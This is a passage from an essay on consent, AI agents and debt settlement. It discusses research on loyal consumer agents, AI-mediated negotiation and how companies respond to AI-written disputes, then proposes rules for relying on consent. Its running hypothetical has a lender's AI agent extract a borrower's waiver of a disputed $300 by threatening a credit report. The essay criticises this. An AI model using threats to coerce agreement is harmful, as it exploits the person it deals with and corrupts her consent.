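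The duty would not apply to the lender's agent in the invented case, because the borrower has delegated nothing to it. Extending the duty to that agent would be a mistake, because it cannot both collect for the lender and put the borrower's interests first. The money-management assistant in a lender's app is a better candidate, because customers ask it to act for them.

A loyal agent is also of little use if companies refuse to deal with it. Van Loo argues that lawmakers should first ensure consumers can get outside help, then make the helpers loyal. He traces the problem to the 1930s, when American legislation strengthened unions for workers and brokers for investors but did nothing similar for consumers. Companies have since blocked many tools that might have filled the gap. Twitter ended free access for Block Party, an app that let people block large numbers of harassers at once, and the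 app failed. Amazon has been blocking shopping agents from other AI companies. Van Loo favours laws that give such tools access to consumers' data. A 2018 California law, for example, lets people obtain their data in a form that software can read.

In debt collection, this would mean requiring lenders to accept disputes from a borrower's authorised agent and to give the agent the borrower's records. This would reduce the lender's information advantage, but even if the agent argued well, the lender would still control the credit report.

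### A neutral agent between the parties

An AI system might instead help both sides. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested one with 344 American adults who negotiated in pairs by text. In each pair, one person played a teacher who had bought a web domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. In the control group, the pair's first agreement was final. In the other group, after the pair reached a deal, the AI model GPT-4.1 interviewed each person in confidence and proposed a revised agreement, which replaced the first only if both accepted it.

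Agreeing on a fallback deal first makes people more willing to talk. A buyer who needs a domain by Friday hides the deadline while the price is still being negotiated, because the seller could charge more. Once she has a deal to fall back on, she can reveal the deadline safely, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too.

Both people accepted the revised agreement in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87 per cent. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.90 in the control group, and also thought the agreement was fairer. But the control group had no second conversation, so some of the difference may have come from the extra attention or from hearing that the new deal was good for both sides. Yang and Nyarko also didn't measure how the agreements worked out, only how people felt immediately afterwards.

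The AI left the price alone in 73 of the 75 pairs and added other terms, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. For the borrower, a similar system might move her instalments to the day after she is paid, which would help her and cost the lender little. It would probably leave the $300 unchanged. Because the first agreement is the fallback, the procedure preserves whatever the stronger side gained by pressure. A fair version for debt settlements would need to start before the borrower gave up her dispute and after the lender withdrew its threat.

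### How institutions may respond

Hoffman predicts in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* that companies will adapt their contracts to consumers who use AI. Hoffman expects companies to make the reasons for refusing a claim vaguer, because software is good at challenging clear rules, and to make the procedures stricter, with short deadlines and more required documents. Companies will also respond to consumers with software of their own. At the insurer Allstate, AI already writes nearly all of the roughly 50,000 messages that claims staff send each day, and the staff only review them.

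A strong letter once showed that a customer was serious enough to hire a lawyer. If anyone can produce one for free, Hoffman expects companies to ignore letters and look for signs that are harder to fake, such as a complaint to a regulator or an appearance in a small-claims court. Customers would then depend on regulators and courts for protection, and these have to be able to handle the volume. He therefore recommends funding regulators better, simplifying small claims and standardising complaints, so that agencies can spot the companies that cause the most trouble.

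Hoffman's forecast rests on a few examples, and competition or the courts may restrain some of the tactics he describes. But companies do have an incentive to use them. A lender facing thousands of AI-written disputes could start rejecting any that arrived after 14 days or on the wrong form. Hoffman thinks helping people comply with such procedures is probably the most useful thing consumers' AI can do, but that these procedures are also what companies are tightening fastest. Regulators who give borrowers' agents a right to file disputes should therefore also limit the procedural reasons for rejecting them.

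### Whether better consent rules are enough

Levinson and Pozen are sceptical of most reforms like these. They find lawmakers in many fields using the same four strategies when consent works badly, each with its own costs. The lending examples in this table are illustrations:

| Strategy | Example for debt settlements | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Accept weaker consent | Courts enforce any recorded "yes" | Agreements say less about what people want |
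| Replace consent with fixed rules | The law bans trading a dispute for a repayment plan | People lose a choice that some would have wanted |
| Strengthen the rules that protect consent | Lenders must explain terms, wait and stop asking | People who depend on the lender may still be unable to refuse |
| Change the background conditions | Borrowers can refinance easily or bargain as a group | Change is slow, and group decisions override some members' choices |

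Levinson and Pozen consider the last strategy the best. Better information and legal protection may improve a weak party's bargains a little, they argue, but will usually fail to protect her while the inequality that produced them remains. Collective bargaining is their main example of reducing that inequality. But a union may need fees from workers who would rather not pay, which they call a trade-off between one kind of consent and another. When the US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that public-sector unions could not charge such fees to workers who had not agreed, it protected those workers' individual consent but weakened their power to bargain together.

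The experiments support Levinson and Pozen's doubts about information. Telling students that they could refuse to hand over their phones made no significant difference, and asking people to confirm a choice did not make their choices more consistent. But Levinson and Pozen group limits on threats with disclosure, and their pessimism seems too broad when it extends to those limits. A rule against reporting disputed debts would leave the borrower poor and tied to her lender, but it would remove the particular loss that made her afraid to refuse, which may be enough for this one decision.

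They also explain why consent should remain central in some fields. A contract without consent would hardly be a contract, and sexual intimacy without it would be barbaric. Even imperfect consent tells us something about what people want and leaves them some control. If courts set the standard for valid consent too high, nobody could rely on ordinary agreements. The officials who would decide in people's place may not deserve more trust either. The case for replacing consent is strongest where consent is mainly a means to another end, such as privacy, and regularly fails to achieve that end.

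On this view, a settlement needs the borrower's consent because it takes away a claim that belongs to her. Credit reporting doesn't need her consent, since its purpose is to provide accurate information about debts. The law can set fair rules for when a lender may report, and the lender should not be able to use its discretion over reporting to get her to agree to something else.

### When to proceed, pause or stop relying on consent

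An institution should proceed on a person's agreement if she understood what she was giving up, had time to consider it, and could have refused without a penalty that the institution chose to add. Losing the benefit on offer counts as such a penalty only if the institution owed it to her anyway or withheld it to force the concession. The evidence that she understood should be stronger the more she gives up, but a clear "yes" on the call is enough for a new payment date.

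The lender should pause so that a borrower can get advice whenever she would give up a legal claim, risk her home or take on a debt she may be unable to repay. It should also pause if she seems confused or distressed, asks for help, or agrees only after refusing repeatedly. The delay must not worsen her position. The AI agent needs permission to stop, and the lender's system should be unable to record a waiver until the pause is over, so that the safeguard does not depend on the agent's judgement of her mood.

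If the institution cannot or will not remove the penalty for refusing, it should stop relying on the person's consent. It may still have another lawful basis for acting. A lender can collect what the loan contract already requires, send a disputed fee to an independent complaints body or ask a court to decide. A benefits office can use a statutory power that the claimant can appeal. These routes have their own safeguards, and the institution must follow them openly. It should not record that the person "agreed". It also cannot use these routes to take something that only her consent could give, such as a waiver of her claim.

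The lender could start a plan for the $900 straight away, because the borrower accepts that she owes it and the plan helps her. It should not accept the waiver she gave on the call, which it got by threatening a report. It should stop making the plan depend on the waiver, hold off reporting the disputed $300, and send her the fee records and contact details for a free debt adviser.

It could then make a separate offer, such as cancelling $150 of the fees if she drops her claim to the rest. That amount equals the average value of her dispute, and settling would spare both sides the trouble of deciding it. If she confirms in writing a week later, after a real chance to get advice, the lender can reasonably rely on her answer. If she refuses or does not reply, the plan continues and someone other than the agent decides whether she owes the fees.
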